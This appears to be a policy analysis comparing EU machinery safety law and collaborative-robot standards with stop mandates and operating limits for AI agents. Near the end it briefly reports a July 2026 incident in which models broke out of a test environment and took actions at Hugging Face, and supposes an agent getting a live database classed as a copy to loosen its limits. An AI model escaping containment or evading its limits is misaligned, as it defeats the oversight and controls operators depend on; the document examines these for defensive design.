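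This is difficult when the developers don't understand their own system. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), a German commentary on the drafts of the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, pointed out that designers of neural networks often could not satisfactorily explain a system's behaviour even afterwards. A manufacturer in that position can still assess what would happen if the system made the worst possible decision, and limit the damage.

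Section 1.2.1 adds requirements for the control system. Some apply to every machine, and others only to machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

| Requirement | Machines covered |
|---|---|
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning | All |
| A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, available for five years after each upload | All |
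| No actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space | Machines that learn |
| Data on how safety software reached its decisions, kept for one year | Machines that learn |
| Correction possible at all times | Machines that learn |

These rules apply more widely than Part A of Annex I, which covers only learning systems that perform safety functions. For example, a robot that learns to pick up boxes faster and is guarded by an ordinary light curtain must stay within its task and movement space, but its learning does not require assessment by a notified body.

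The rule on changed settings allows a machine to learn as long as it stays within its safety limits. If a robot may move at up to 0.25 metres per second when people are nearby, it may learn to work more efficiently within that limit. It may not learn to move at 0.4 metres per second to save time, and an operator may not teach it to. The safest design keeps the limit in a separate program that the learning system cannot edit.

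If a detector slowly gets worse over two years and then misses someone, the one-year record will probably no longer include data from the start of the decline. The five-year log would show which versions people had uploaded, but perhaps not what the system had learned between uploads. Both records exist only to prove compliance to an authority that asks for them, so an injured worker cannot demand them under this section. Launer and Karrasch note that the EU's new product liability rules will require manufacturers to disclose relevant evidence when someone has a plausible claim, but a manufacturer can't disclose evidence it has deleted.

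The Regulation also does not specify how detailed the data must be. A detector that makes ten decisions a second for 16 hours a day, 240 days a year, makes about 138 million decisions a year. Recording the results at 100 bytes each would take about 14 gigabytes. Keeping a 100-kilobyte image with each decision would take about 14 terabytes and would in effect film the workforce for a year. A manufacturer could reasonably keep brief results for every decision and images only for stops, near misses and uncertain cases. But a detector may miss someone and still assign high confidence to its result, in which case no image would be kept.

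### What a duty to correct adds to a stop

Section 1.2.1 requires that it be possible "at all times to correct" a learning machine in order to maintain its inherent safety. Stopping the machine does not correct it. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned a shortcut that passes too close to a walkway. An emergency stop halts the robot but leaves its learned settings unchanged, so it will take the shortcut again after a reset. To correct it, someone has to restore an earlier version, block the route or retrain the robot.

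The two duties also belong to different stages of risk reduction. Inherent safety is part of the design, which the law puts first, while the emergency stop is a backup. Most machines have a finished design when they are sold, but a learning machine partly redesigns itself afterwards, so somebody must be able to repair the design as well as stop the machine.

The clause does not specify who must be able to make the correction, how fast, or what counts as one. Because it is a design rule, it probably requires a machine that can accept a correction, not a technician on call. The words "at all times" suggest that if only the manufacturer can correct a robot, through an online service, compliance would be hard to defend if that service went down. Keeping an earlier, tested version of the software on the robot would solve much of this problem.

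Restoring an earlier version that a notified body has already approved should also avoid the need for new approval. After an EU type-examination, in which the notified body examines the design and a specimen, a change that may affect compliance needs further approval. A retrained detector might therefore have to wait while the current one stays switched off. Restoring the earlier version is technically safer too, because retraining can fix one mistake and introduce others.

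If an AI mandate requires only a stop, a company must choose between running a faulty system and running none, which gives it a reason to hesitate. Being able to correct the system gives it a third option. Anthropic made such a correction in June 2026, when it added a new classifier for Fable while the model was offline. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to providing for correction in its optional measures, which include moving operations to an earlier version. A mandate could make this compulsory by requiring developers to keep a tested earlier version that they can restore within a stated time. But correction should not delay a stop. Knight Capital's staff made the firm's losses worse by trying to repair its software while it was still trading.

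### A camera that stops a robot

Suppose a company makes a camera system that monitors the floor around an industrial robot and triggers a stop when it detects a person. One version stops learning before it is sold, while another keeps learning from images of the factory where it is used. The table is based on the narrow reading of "self-evolving".

| | Frozen before sale | Keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
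| Sold separately | Part B, item 15 (devices that detect people): the maker may assess it alone only if it follows harmonised standards that cover everything | Part A, item 5: a notified body must assess it |
| Built in by the robot's manufacturer | Part of the robot, which is not in Annex I, so the manufacturer assesses it | Part A, item 6: a notified body must assess the camera system |

On Intertek's reading, the frozen versions would move to the right-hand column. The dispute may make little practical difference for now to a frozen camera system sold separately, because even a Part B product needs a notified body if standards don't fully cover the requirements. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, especially on AI and cybersecurity. A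 company that already holds a certificate under the 2006 Directive can get a supplementary one that covers only the new requirements.

The bottom left cell is the weak point. A robot manufacturer that develops its own frozen detector could probably assess it without outside help. A notified body would have to assess the same software in a separate box, even though the risk to workers in front of the robot is the same.

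Both versions must meet the general rules. A mistake in the software must not create a hazard, the log must record new versions, and the system must give a stop command if it can no longer protect people, for example because the lens is dirty. The technical documentation must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits, its data, and how the company tested it. The robot still needs an emergency stop button, in case the camera misses someone.

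The learning version has to meet the extra requirements as well. Suppose operators can mark a stop as a false alarm, and the system learns from their feedback. On a busy day they may dismiss every stop, including the correct ones. The system could then learn to ignore a worker who is half hidden behind a pallet, which is the kind of change that Section 1.2.1 forbids. The company could prevent this by letting the system become more cautious by itself but never less. It could also collect the images, train a new version elsewhere, test it and install it as an update. The camera would then not change between updates, which would make it much easier to assess.

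The law does not prescribe a test for learning systems. To test the frozen version, a notified body could send people past the camera in different clothes, postures and lighting, some of them partly hidden. If the camera misses nobody in about 30,000 independent trials, the body can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one person in 10,000.

A camera that misses one person in 10,000 is not reliable enough. If ten people an hour walk up to the robot, the camera will miss one every 1,000 hours, or almost four a year at 16 hours a day and 240 days a year. Performance level d, a common target for robot safety functions, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To match it, the camera could miss no more than one person in ten million, and showing that by trials alone would take about 30 million trials. The comparison is rough, because performance levels mainly measure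 how often parts fail, and a camera that misses someone in one frame may detect them in the next, but the gap is a factor of 1,000. An assessor would need other evidence, or a second safeguard that works differently, such as a laser scanner.

For the learning version, any such result describes the camera only on the day of the test. Testing the limits on its learning would be more useful. The notified body could feed the system a thousand wrong "false alarm" reports and check that it still detects people. It could then restore the previous version, check whether the old behaviour returns, and confirm that the records show both changes. It could also require the camera to pass a fixed set of tests before using anything new it has learned. An auditor could similarly test an AI agent that has a memory by trying to teach it to ignore a stop command.

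### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach

Annex I to the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in Section A products must meet the Act's requirements directly. For Section B products, nearly all of those requirements apply only once the product's own law adopts them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026.

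The Commission will set the replacement requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts under a power granted by the legislators and which Parliament or the Council can block. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until the Commission cites machinery standards on AI, manufacturers can gain a presumption of conformity by following the AI Act's standards.

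The AI Act's stop duty, which is part of its human oversight rules, will enter the same annex as the emergency stop. The AI Act requires a halt "in a safe state", whereas the emergency stop must be as quick as possible without creating additional risks. For most machines, one button could satisfy both. But stopping a camera system that protects people from a robot leaves them unprotected if the robot keeps moving, even if the camera system itself halts safely. The Commission should therefore make clear that stopping a protective AI system must also stop whatever it protects people from.

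The new requirements may also not cover the robot manufacturer's built-in frozen detector, because they will apply only to AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. As Launer and Karrasch explain, a safety component is high-risk under that article only if it, or the product it is part of, needs a third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, the built-in detector needs none, so the gap in machinery law would carry over into the rules meant to supplement it.

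### Industry's case and the workers' case

Industry supports the move, arguing that one machine should have one set of rules. Without the move, EUROGIP explains, a manufacturer might have had to assess the AI component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. About 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union, and such companies are less able than large ones to pay for two procedures.

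The saving may be smaller than this suggests. Before the move, Launer and Karrasch pointed out that a manufacturer could already combine the documentation for both laws, and that the machinery authority would also have supervised the AI. Still, only bodies designated under the AI Act can carry out its third-party assessments, so some manufacturers would have needed one body designated under both laws, or two separate bodies.

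Critics speaking for workers object that the change puts simplicity ahead of safety. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards or human judgement, and that workers can die if it fails. The article therefore considers robust requirements a necessity rather than an administrative burden, and calls for failures to be traceable and oversight to be effective.

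TÜV AI.Lab made a more detailed case in March 2026, during the negotiations. It compared twelve sets of EU product rules and found requirements specific to AI in only one, the Machinery Regulation, which covered just some of the risks. TÜV AI.Lab warned that if the AI Act no longer applied directly to these products, there would be a regulatory gap of five to ten years even in the best case, because new rules and standards for each sector would take that long. In the worst case the gap would be permanent, because Parliament's proposal did not oblige anyone to write the rules.

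The final law addresses much of that criticism. It moved only machinery, which already had some AI rules, and it requires the Commission to act by August 2028. The AI Act's own requirements for AI in regulated products begin to apply that same month, so machinery workers will wait no longer than anyone else if the Commission is on time. In the meantime, the existing Annex III will apply from January 2027.

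The Commission may be late, since standards for the AI Act were late and the machinery guide is still incomplete. The law has no fallback if the delegated acts are late, so the AI Act's duties do not return in the meantime. The legislators could have avoided this by making those duties apply to machinery from 2 August 2028 unless the delegated acts were ready.

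## Limiting what the system can do instead of stopping it

A fenced robot can follow the simple rule of stopping whenever someone opens the gate. People rarely need to go in while it is working, so the rule reduces production only slightly. According to BSI, robot safety traditionally meant keeping operators out while the robot was active, so many jobs that need human hands could not be automated.

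Requiring a robot to stop whenever someone is within reach is impractical when a person and a robot share a bench. If a worker brings the robot a part every 30 seconds and stays within reach for ten, the robot would stand still for a third of the shift. An emergency stop button would be too slow, because an arm half a metre away can hit someone before anyone reaches the button. Designers therefore began to limit a robot's speed and force around people, and how close it could get to them.

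### Four ways to share a workspace

In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. It describes four methods:

- **Monitored standstill.** The robot stops when a person enters the shared space. As in an operational stop, its motors stay energised. The 2016 text called this a safety-rated monitored stop.
- **Hand guiding.** A person moves the arm by hand, and the motors follow.
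- **Speed and separation monitoring.** Sensors measure the distance between the robot and any person. *Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* sums up the method as a simple rule: the closer the person comes, the slower the robot moves.
- **Power and force limiting.** The robot may touch people, but not hard enough to exceed a limit for the part of the body it touches.

Monitored standstill still interrupts the work, so it suits jobs where people enter only now and then. Power and force limiting is the only method that allows for a collision.

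In 2025 ISO moved most of this material into ISO 10218, its main robot safety standard. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that combine a robot with tools and safeguards in a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the new editions with those of 2011. The formula for the distance between robot and person is now binding. The force limits are in a non-binding annex, but the binding text refers to them, and an integrator who relies on them must measure contact forces and pressures.

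Part 1 keeps the emergency stop and the protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers. It adds monitored standstill and two functions that keep the robot from moving too fast to stop within a set time or distance. A binding annex lists which safety functions are compulsory and which are optional. Choosing one of the four methods does not exempt a robot installation in the EU from the emergency stop requirement in Annex III.

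Part 1 now also bases the required reliability of a robot's safety functions on how much harm the robot can do. A Class I robot has an arm of at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 newtons (N) and moves at no more than 0.25 m/s. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its safety functions need to reach only PL b. All other robots need PL d, which has an upper limit on dangerous failures ten times lower. A manufacturer can therefore qualify for the less strict requirement by building a lighter, weaker and slower robot.

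### How far apart the robot and the person must stay

The ISO 13855 formula for light curtains assumes that the danger stays in one place. A robot arm can move towards the person, so the formula for speed and separation monitoring has more terms. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give it as:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

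Sh is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, Sr is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and Ss is how far it moves while braking. C is the same allowance for reach as in the light curtain formula. Zd and Zr allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the last three terms add up to 0.2 m. The robot then takes 0.4 seconds to brake from 1.0 m/s, or 0.2 seconds from 0.5 m/s. If it brakes steadily, it covers half the distance it would have covered at its starting speed in the same time.

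| | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.48 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 1.0 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.20 m | 0.5 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.05 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Required distance | 1.30 m | 0.78 m |

Slowing down lets the robot keep working with someone about 0.8 m away instead of 1.3 m. Most of the gain comes from the person walking less far before the robot stops, because a slower robot stops sooner. If the robot halved its speed but still took 0.4 seconds to brake, the distance would fall only to 1.15 m.

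The distance should be no longer than necessary, because every extra centimetre makes the robot slow down more often. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, many factories instead set one constant speed for the worst collision possible at that workplace, which lengthens every cycle. In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) built a laser scanning system that calculates the arm's next position from the robot's own program rather than estimating it from recent movements. It worked safely, but only within limited ranges of robot and human speed.

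Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that existing sensors cannot distinguish a worker from a driverless cart, so the robot slows down for both. They propose using thermal cameras to recognise people and allowing the robot to keep a shorter distance from carts, which would save time. In their tests the cameras could detect a person up to 4 m away. Mistaking a cart for a person would slow production by a few seconds, but the opposite mistake would let the robot come too close to a worker. Because of that risk, a sensor that can relax a limit has to be much more reliable than one that can only tighten it.

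### How hard the robot may push

ISO/TS 15066 sets its force limits by body region. In slow contact, where the robot may press a body part against something, it allows 65 N on the face, 140 N on the hands and fingers, and 160 N on the forearm. A force of 65 N is the weight of about 6.6 kg. A Class I robot, with its maximum of 50 N, stays below even the limit for the face.

The limits come mainly from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pressure began to hurt. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how the specification turns such a limit into a maximum speed. It treats the flesh as a spring between two masses. When a robot hits an arm that is free to move, the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. By then the flesh has absorbed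 this much energy:

½ × v² / (1/mR + 1/mH)

Here v is the robot's speed before impact, mR is the mass of the robot that takes part in the collision, and mH is the mass of the body part. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F² / 2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = (F / √k) × √(1/mR + 1/mH)

Suppose the robot's moving parts weigh 20 kg and it carries 2 kg. The specification counts half the moving mass plus the load, which gives 12 kg. It assigns the forearm 2 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. Suppose also that the forearm has a stiffness of 40,000 N/m. The specification generally doubles the force limit for impacts shorter than half a second, so F is 320 N:

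v = (320 / 200) × √(1/12 + 1/2) ≈ 1.2 m/s

A forearm resting against a table cannot move away. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped body part as having infinite mass, which removes 1/mH from the formula. With the slow-contact limit of 160 N, the allowed speed falls to about 0.23 m/s. The same robot could move five times as fast in open space as beside a table.

These figures are less exact than they look. The Mainz study measured only slow pressure, so the limits for impacts depend on a multiplier. Its subjects were healthy adults, and ISO/TS 15066 acknowledges that the data are limited and that the values may change. Later experiments have measured impacts directly and distinguished the onset of pain from the most pain a person can tolerate. The rule for the robot's mass is often too cautious, but in some arm positions it underestimates the mass and allows too high a speed.

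A more basic criticism is that a robot holding a knife can cut someone while staying within its force limit. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so under a skin limit of 150 N per square centimetre, a blunt part touching one square centimetre may push with 150 N, but a tool tip a tenth of that size may push with only 15 N, and a blade can cut with less than that. The robot safety expert Roberta Nelson Shea answered this objection in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. She said that a force-limited robot handling a knife is not an acceptable collaborative application and "should be properly guarded".

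The 2025 standard reflects this answer by dropping the term "collaborative robot" and referring only to collaborative applications, which include the tool, the workpiece and the task program. An integrator therefore can't rely on the robot's design alone to make an application safe. Similarly, even if a language model passes its developer's safety tests, those tests don't establish what it can do once a company connects it to a payment system.

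### Continuous limits on an AI agent

Like the robot at the bench, an AI agent that manages a company's accounts is always close to something it could damage, so a monitor that halted it near every sensitive system would halt it constantly. A better stop shortens how long a faulty agent does harm. Limiting what the agent can do lowers the rate of harm, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

Suppose an agent may send up to 20 payments an hour of at most €500 each. If it starts paying forged invoices and nobody notices for three days, the company could lose 20 × 500 × 72 = €720,000. Capping total payments at €5,000 a day would reduce the possible loss to €15,000. Without this daily cap, the limits on speed and size still allow a large loss. The cap also has to cover all copies of the agent together, since 50 copies with a separate cap each could lose €250,000 a day.

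| Limit | What it does before anyone notices a problem | How harm can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Restricts the number of actions per hour | A single action does great damage |
| Spending cap | Restricts the total loss in money | The agent does harm that costs it nothing, such as leaking a file |
| Narrow permissions | Block whole kinds of action | The agent misuses an action it is allowed to take |
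| Approval of single actions | Holds each action until a person agrees | The person agrees without checking |

In the July 2026 incident, a limit of ten actions an hour would have cut the number of recovered actions at Hugging Face from about 17,600 to about 1,080. It might not have prevented the download of the private code repositories, which may have taken only a handful of actions. A person asked to approve every action would have received a request every 22 seconds on average and would soon have stopped reading the requests. Approval is more useful for the few actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting a database.

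The test environment was supposed to block outside connections, which would have prevented the intrusion, but the models broke out of it. Like a stop, a limit has to be outside the agent's control. ISO 10218 also requires ways to verify the settings of software safety functions, such as a checksum, a short code calculated from the settings that reveals any change. A company could check its agents' limits against the approved version in the same way before renewing the agents' permission to run.

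Limits can also tighten near danger, as in speed and separation monitoring. An agent might work freely on a copy of a database, work slowly on the live one, and need approval to delete records. As with the thermal cameras, the difficult part is deciding when to relax the limits. If an agent could make the system classify the live database as a copy, it would get the looser limit where it could do the most damage.

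Such limits make a system less useful. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot could meet the safety limits just by staying switched off, and an agent with no permissions is equally safe. Hartmann and colleagues expect faster robots will often do better with separation monitoring or a fence than with force limits. Similarly, an AI developer may find it cheaper to run a fast agent in a closed environment than to slow it down in an open one. A mandate could leave that choice to the developer. It could also accept a less rigorously tested stop for an agent that can do little harm, as with Class I robots.

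A system with limits still needs a stop, because a faulty agent with a cap of €5,000 a day can lose that amount every day until someone halts it.

### Graduated measures in the US bill

H.R. 9917, the bill before the U.S. Congress, comes closest to such limits with its optional graduated measures, such as slowing inference or restricting a capability. But the framework applies only "when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident", so someone has to find that evidence first. A robot's force limit applies from the moment the robot starts running, even if nobody has reason to suspect a fault.

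Some measures also target the harm more precisely than others. Halving a model's inference rate slows useful and harmful work alike, and a slow agent can still delete a database with one command. Restricting a capability is more like limiting a machine's force, because it can prevent the harmful action and leave the rest available. If the Secretary of Homeland Security adopts the framework, the rule should require some of these restrictions during normal operation, with tighter ones ready for when evidence of a risk appears.

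### What AI lacks is a measure like force

Force limits work because force can be measured and greater force causes greater injury. An integrator can measure the robot's force with an instrument before any worker comes near it. Nobody has a comparable quantity for AI agents in general, though money comes close for an agent that makes payments. For most other work, the things that are easy to count, such as actions, words or computing power, are poor measures of potential harm. For example, one email containing a customer's medical file can do more harm than a million routine messages.

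The US bill illustrates the gap. It uses computing costs to decide which systems to cover, which is like regulating robots by weight. Weight matters in a collision, but so do speed, the body part hit and whether the person can move away. The bill's definition of an incident includes deaths and economic damage, which are direct measures of harm but can be counted only afterwards.

There may never be a single measure of potential harm for every AI system, but developers could build one for each kind of use. They could borrow two criteria from the European Union's Machinery Regulation. When the Commission judges how risky a category of machines is, it must consider, among other things, how reversible the harm would be and how many people it could affect. A developer could score each of an agent's actions on the same two criteria. Reading a public web page would score near zero, while deleting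 the only copy of a hospital's records would score very high. The developer could then limit the agent's total score per hour. The scores would be rough at first, and developers would have to check them against records of past incidents to see whether high scores went with serious harm.

Until such records exist, a low threshold can make up for some of the uncertainty. The robot limits are set where pain begins, well before serious injury, so a moderate error is more likely to cause a bruise than a broken bone. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a cap at a loss the company can still reverse or repay.

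## Dividing duties between maker and user

EU law divides responsibility for emergency stops between the manufacturer and the employer, because a manufacturer can fit a working stop but cannot prevent a factory from later stacking pallets in front of the button. Product law, which includes the Machinery Regulation, binds the manufacturer, while workplace law binds the employer whose staff use the machine.

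### What the employer must do

The European Union's *Directive 2009/104/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) sets out the employer's duties for any machine, apparatus, tool or installation used at work. The employer must choose equipment that suits the work and the hazards of the site, maintain it throughout its working life, and train the workers who use it. Where safety depends on how the equipment is installed, a competent person must inspect it before its first use and again after it is moved. Equipment that could deteriorate dangerously needs periodic inspections, plus extra ones after events such as an accident, a modification or a long idle period.

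Under the Directive, all work equipment needs a control that stops it completely and safely. Whether it also needs an emergency stop depends on its hazards and its "normal stopping time".

Great Britain has similar rules in the UK Government's *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* (1998), known as PUWER. Regulation 16 requires employers to provide, where appropriate, "one or more readily accessible emergency stop controls". Equipment is exempt if the nature of its hazards and the time its ordinary stop takes make an emergency stop unnecessary. PUWER also requires training for supervisors and managers, who may be the ones deciding whether a line keeps running.

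These tests are looser than product law, which requires an emergency stop unless one of two exceptions applies. The difference hardly matters for newer machines, because the employer must also make sure that a machine meets the product rules that applied when it was new. If a newer lathe lacks an emergency stop that those rules required, both the manufacturer and the employer have broken the law.

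### Machines older than the product rules

The 1989 Machinery Directive applied to new machines, so it did not cover a press that had been in a factory since 1975. Workplace law required employers to bring equipment already in use at the end of 1992 up to the European Union's minimum requirements, including the stop clauses, by the end of 1996. In Britain, *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1992* (UK Government, 1992) applied the stop rules to this older equipment from 1 January 1997.

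The minimum requirements do not necessarily call for the same measures as the rules for new machines. An employer might therefore have been able to add a button that cut the old press's power instead of replacing its whole control system.

The AI Act has no comparable rule for most older systems. They can stay in use without a stop until someone significantly changes their design, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. Legislators could copy the machinery solution by giving deployers, the organisations that use AI professionally, four years to add a simpler stop or retire the system.

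### When the user becomes the manufacturer

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a company that builds a conveyor for its own use has the same duties as a manufacturer that builds conveyors for sale.

The same applies to a company that joins machines into a line, if it arranges and controls them so that they "function as an integral whole". In its guidance *In situ manufacture or assembly of work equipment and plant*, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, looks for a common function, a common control system, and links that let each machine affect the others. The European Commission's guide to the 2006 Directive explains that a line's safety depends on both the machines and the connections between them. Whoever puts the line together must therefore assess the whole, but does not have to redo the original manufacturers' design work. HSE expects the line builder to check each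 machine's declaration, instructions and markings, and to look for obvious defects such as a missing guard.

Companies sometimes overlook this duty. Engineers Ireland's *Partly completed equipment when machines aren't quite machines* advises naming the responsible party in the contract. Otherwise, the end user will probably be responsible, and people may miss the task when they commission the line.

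### Three machines with three buttons

Suppose a factory buys a press, a conveyor and a stacker from three manufacturers. Each machine complies with the law and has an emergency stop that halts only that machine. The factory connects all three to one controller, which slows the press when the stacker is full.

A worker's sleeve catches where the conveyor feeds the stacker. A colleague hits the nearest button, which stops the conveyor, but the stacker's arm keeps moving at 0.2 metres per second. If the colleague takes another 2.5 seconds to reach and press the stacker's button, the arm travels a further 0.5 metres. None of the manufacturers made a mistake, because none knew which machines would be next to theirs.

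The factory did know, and as the line's manufacturer it has to deal with the danger:

1. Assess the hazards where the machines meet.
2. Decide which machines each button must stop. A button near the stacker should halt the conveyor too, and also the press if it would otherwise push sheets into the blockage.
3. Connect the buttons to a shared safety circuit and test it.
4. Document the connections, sign a declaration for the whole line and mark it.

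The shared stop may also be less reliable than the separate ones. Suppose each machine's stop has a probability of dangerous failure of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which meets performance level c, the minimum for an emergency stop. If the worker is safe only when both the conveyor and the stacker halt, and the factory treats this as one safety function, the probabilities add up to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That meets only level b, even before counting the new circuit, so the factory would need better components or a second channel.

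The rules on assemblies can also discourage a shared stop. According to Drives & Controls' *Complex assemblies*, machines probably need a CE marking as a line once some controls affect the entire installation, but probably not if they merely exchange signals and no safety circuit covers them all. A factory could avoid paperwork by leaving out the shared stop that the trapped worker needs. Workplace law reduces this incentive because it covers installations as well as single machines. The employer must provide an emergency stop where the hazards require one, whether or not the line needs its own CE marking.

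### Substantial modification

Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change, made after sale or first use, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that can't be added without altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

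Suppose the factory doubles the stacker's speed with a software change that the stacker's manufacturer did not plan. The modification is substantial if the faster arm needs a light curtain and connecting the curtain means altering the safety controls. Under Article 18, the factory then has the manufacturer's duties for the stacker, including a new conformity assessment. It does not have those duties for the press if the change does not affect the press. If the existing fence still protects everyone, the modification is not substantial, and the factory has only its duties as an employer.

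This definition mentions guards and protective devices, but the standards class the emergency stop as a complementary measure. A change that required only another stop button might therefore not count as a substantial modification. None of the guide chapters that IBF Solutions lists as published covers substantial modification.

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act also divides duties between maker and user. Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into a high-risk system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A machine manufacturer has less freedom. According to the European Commission's guide, a machine that lacks only its guards or safety components cannot go on sale, so the manufacturer cannot leave them for the customer to fit.

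Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the deployer's duties, which overlap only partly with an employer's:

| Task | Employer with a machine | Deployer of a high-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing people | Train everyone who uses it | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Checking | Inspect it where installation or deterioration could make it unsafe, and after exceptional events | Monitor it in use, following the provider's instructions |
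| Responding to a risk | Take measures to minimise the risk | Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities |

The AI Act is stricter about suspending use and expressly requires that the people in charge have the authority to act. But it does not expressly require the deployer to test the stop. A provider can fill that gap by including regular tests in the instructions, which the deployer must follow.

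Article 25 works like the machinery rule on modification. A company becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. For example, a recruitment firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants takes on the provider's duties, including providing the stop. The original provider must normally give the firm information and technical access, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, in which case the firm could be responsible for a stop it cannot fully build.

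### Who can cut off what

Most AI services involve more companies than the AI Act's two main roles suggest. The layers of a shutdown are spread among them:

| Party | What it can cut off | What it may be unable to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Inference and customers' access | The agent's logins elsewhere, and orders already placed |
| Firm that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular use) and runs the result | Its own version | The original model and other versions |
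| Firm that connects the model to tools | The agent's program, task queues, and any logins the firm issued | The model itself, and accounts the firm does not manage |
| Cloud host | The servers and network connections it rents out | Anything on another host |
| Deployer | Its staff's access, and its own accounts with banks and suppliers | Servers and programs that other companies run |

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to order stock. One company runs the model, another built the agent and connected it to suppliers, and a third rents out the servers. If the agent starts placing false orders, the retailer can close its supplier accounts but cannot stop the agent's program. The server company can stop the program but may not know which server it is on. Each company has a working stop control, as in the factory, but none can stop everything. If a full stop needs all four companies, and each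 independently responds in time 95% of the time, the stop succeeds about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

The company that connected the agent to its tools most resembles the builder of the production line. It chose the parts and knows how they interact, so it is best placed to provide one stop command that reaches them all, but only if the other companies' systems accept it.

Machinery law's category of partly completed machinery also fits the model developer's position. The European Commission's guide generally puts industrial robot arms in this category because they usually have no specific application until someone adds a tool and a task. The arm's maker supplies assembly instructions, and the builder of the final machine makes the application safe. The 2006 Directive did not require partly completed machinery to meet the essential requirements, but Article 11 of the European Union's Machinery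 Regulation requires its manufacturer to meet the relevant ones. An AI mandate could similarly require model developers to supply a documented stop connection that other companies can build into their systems.

Cloud hosts need a different rule, because they may know nothing about the agent. PUWER applies to anyone who controls work equipment in the course of business, but only "to the extent of" that control. It exempts a company that has sold the equipment, but the exemption does not mention ordinary rental. AI services and cloud servers are more like rented equipment than sold equipment, because the supplier can still switch them off. If a host's duties were limited to what it controls, it would have to disconnect a server on a valid request but would not have to judge the agent's behaviour.

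### What the US bill leaves to customers

H.R. 9917, the bill before the U.S. Congress, puts its duty on large operators. These include companies that build a covered AI system into their own product, if they offer the AI to others and reach the bill's revenue threshold. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith reads this as covering model developers and the first companies that build systems on their models. Ordinary business users would fall outside it, and Bhargava points out that they lack the technical means to build stop functions.

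The U.S. Congress bill gives those users very little control. An operator must be able to suspend a risky account, but it does not have to act when the customer asks. It must report a covered incident to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days, but it has to notify users only after a government order, and only as far as practicable.

AI customers therefore have to obtain a stop through their contracts, whereas machinery buyers don't have to bargain for one. Bhargava says some companies already ask for a stop because they cannot unplug software that runs on somebody else's computers. A large bank can probably negotiate such a clause, but a dental practice will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

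The bill also gives customers no duties. A hospital that relies on a covered model would not have to train staff to recognise a fault, decide who may call for a stop, or prepare to work without the model. If the government ordered a shutdown, the operator could comply fully even if the hospital had no plan.

### One responsible party or two

The case for a single responsible party is that shared duties are easy to neglect, as with the production line whose contract names nobody as responsible. With AI, it can also be hard to show who caused the harm. If a company fine-tunes a supplier's model and the result injures someone, Bhargava expects a complicated dispute over the model, the data and how each party managed its part. A single responsible party would give victims and inspectors someone to approach first.

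Both the manufacturer and the employer need duties, however, because they control different things. Only the manufacturer can design a reliable stop circuit into a machine before sale, and only the employer can keep the button clear. A duty on manufacturers alone would have missed the older presses, which were already in use. The death at Ajin USA, which had not provided safety locks, shows why the employer's duty matters.

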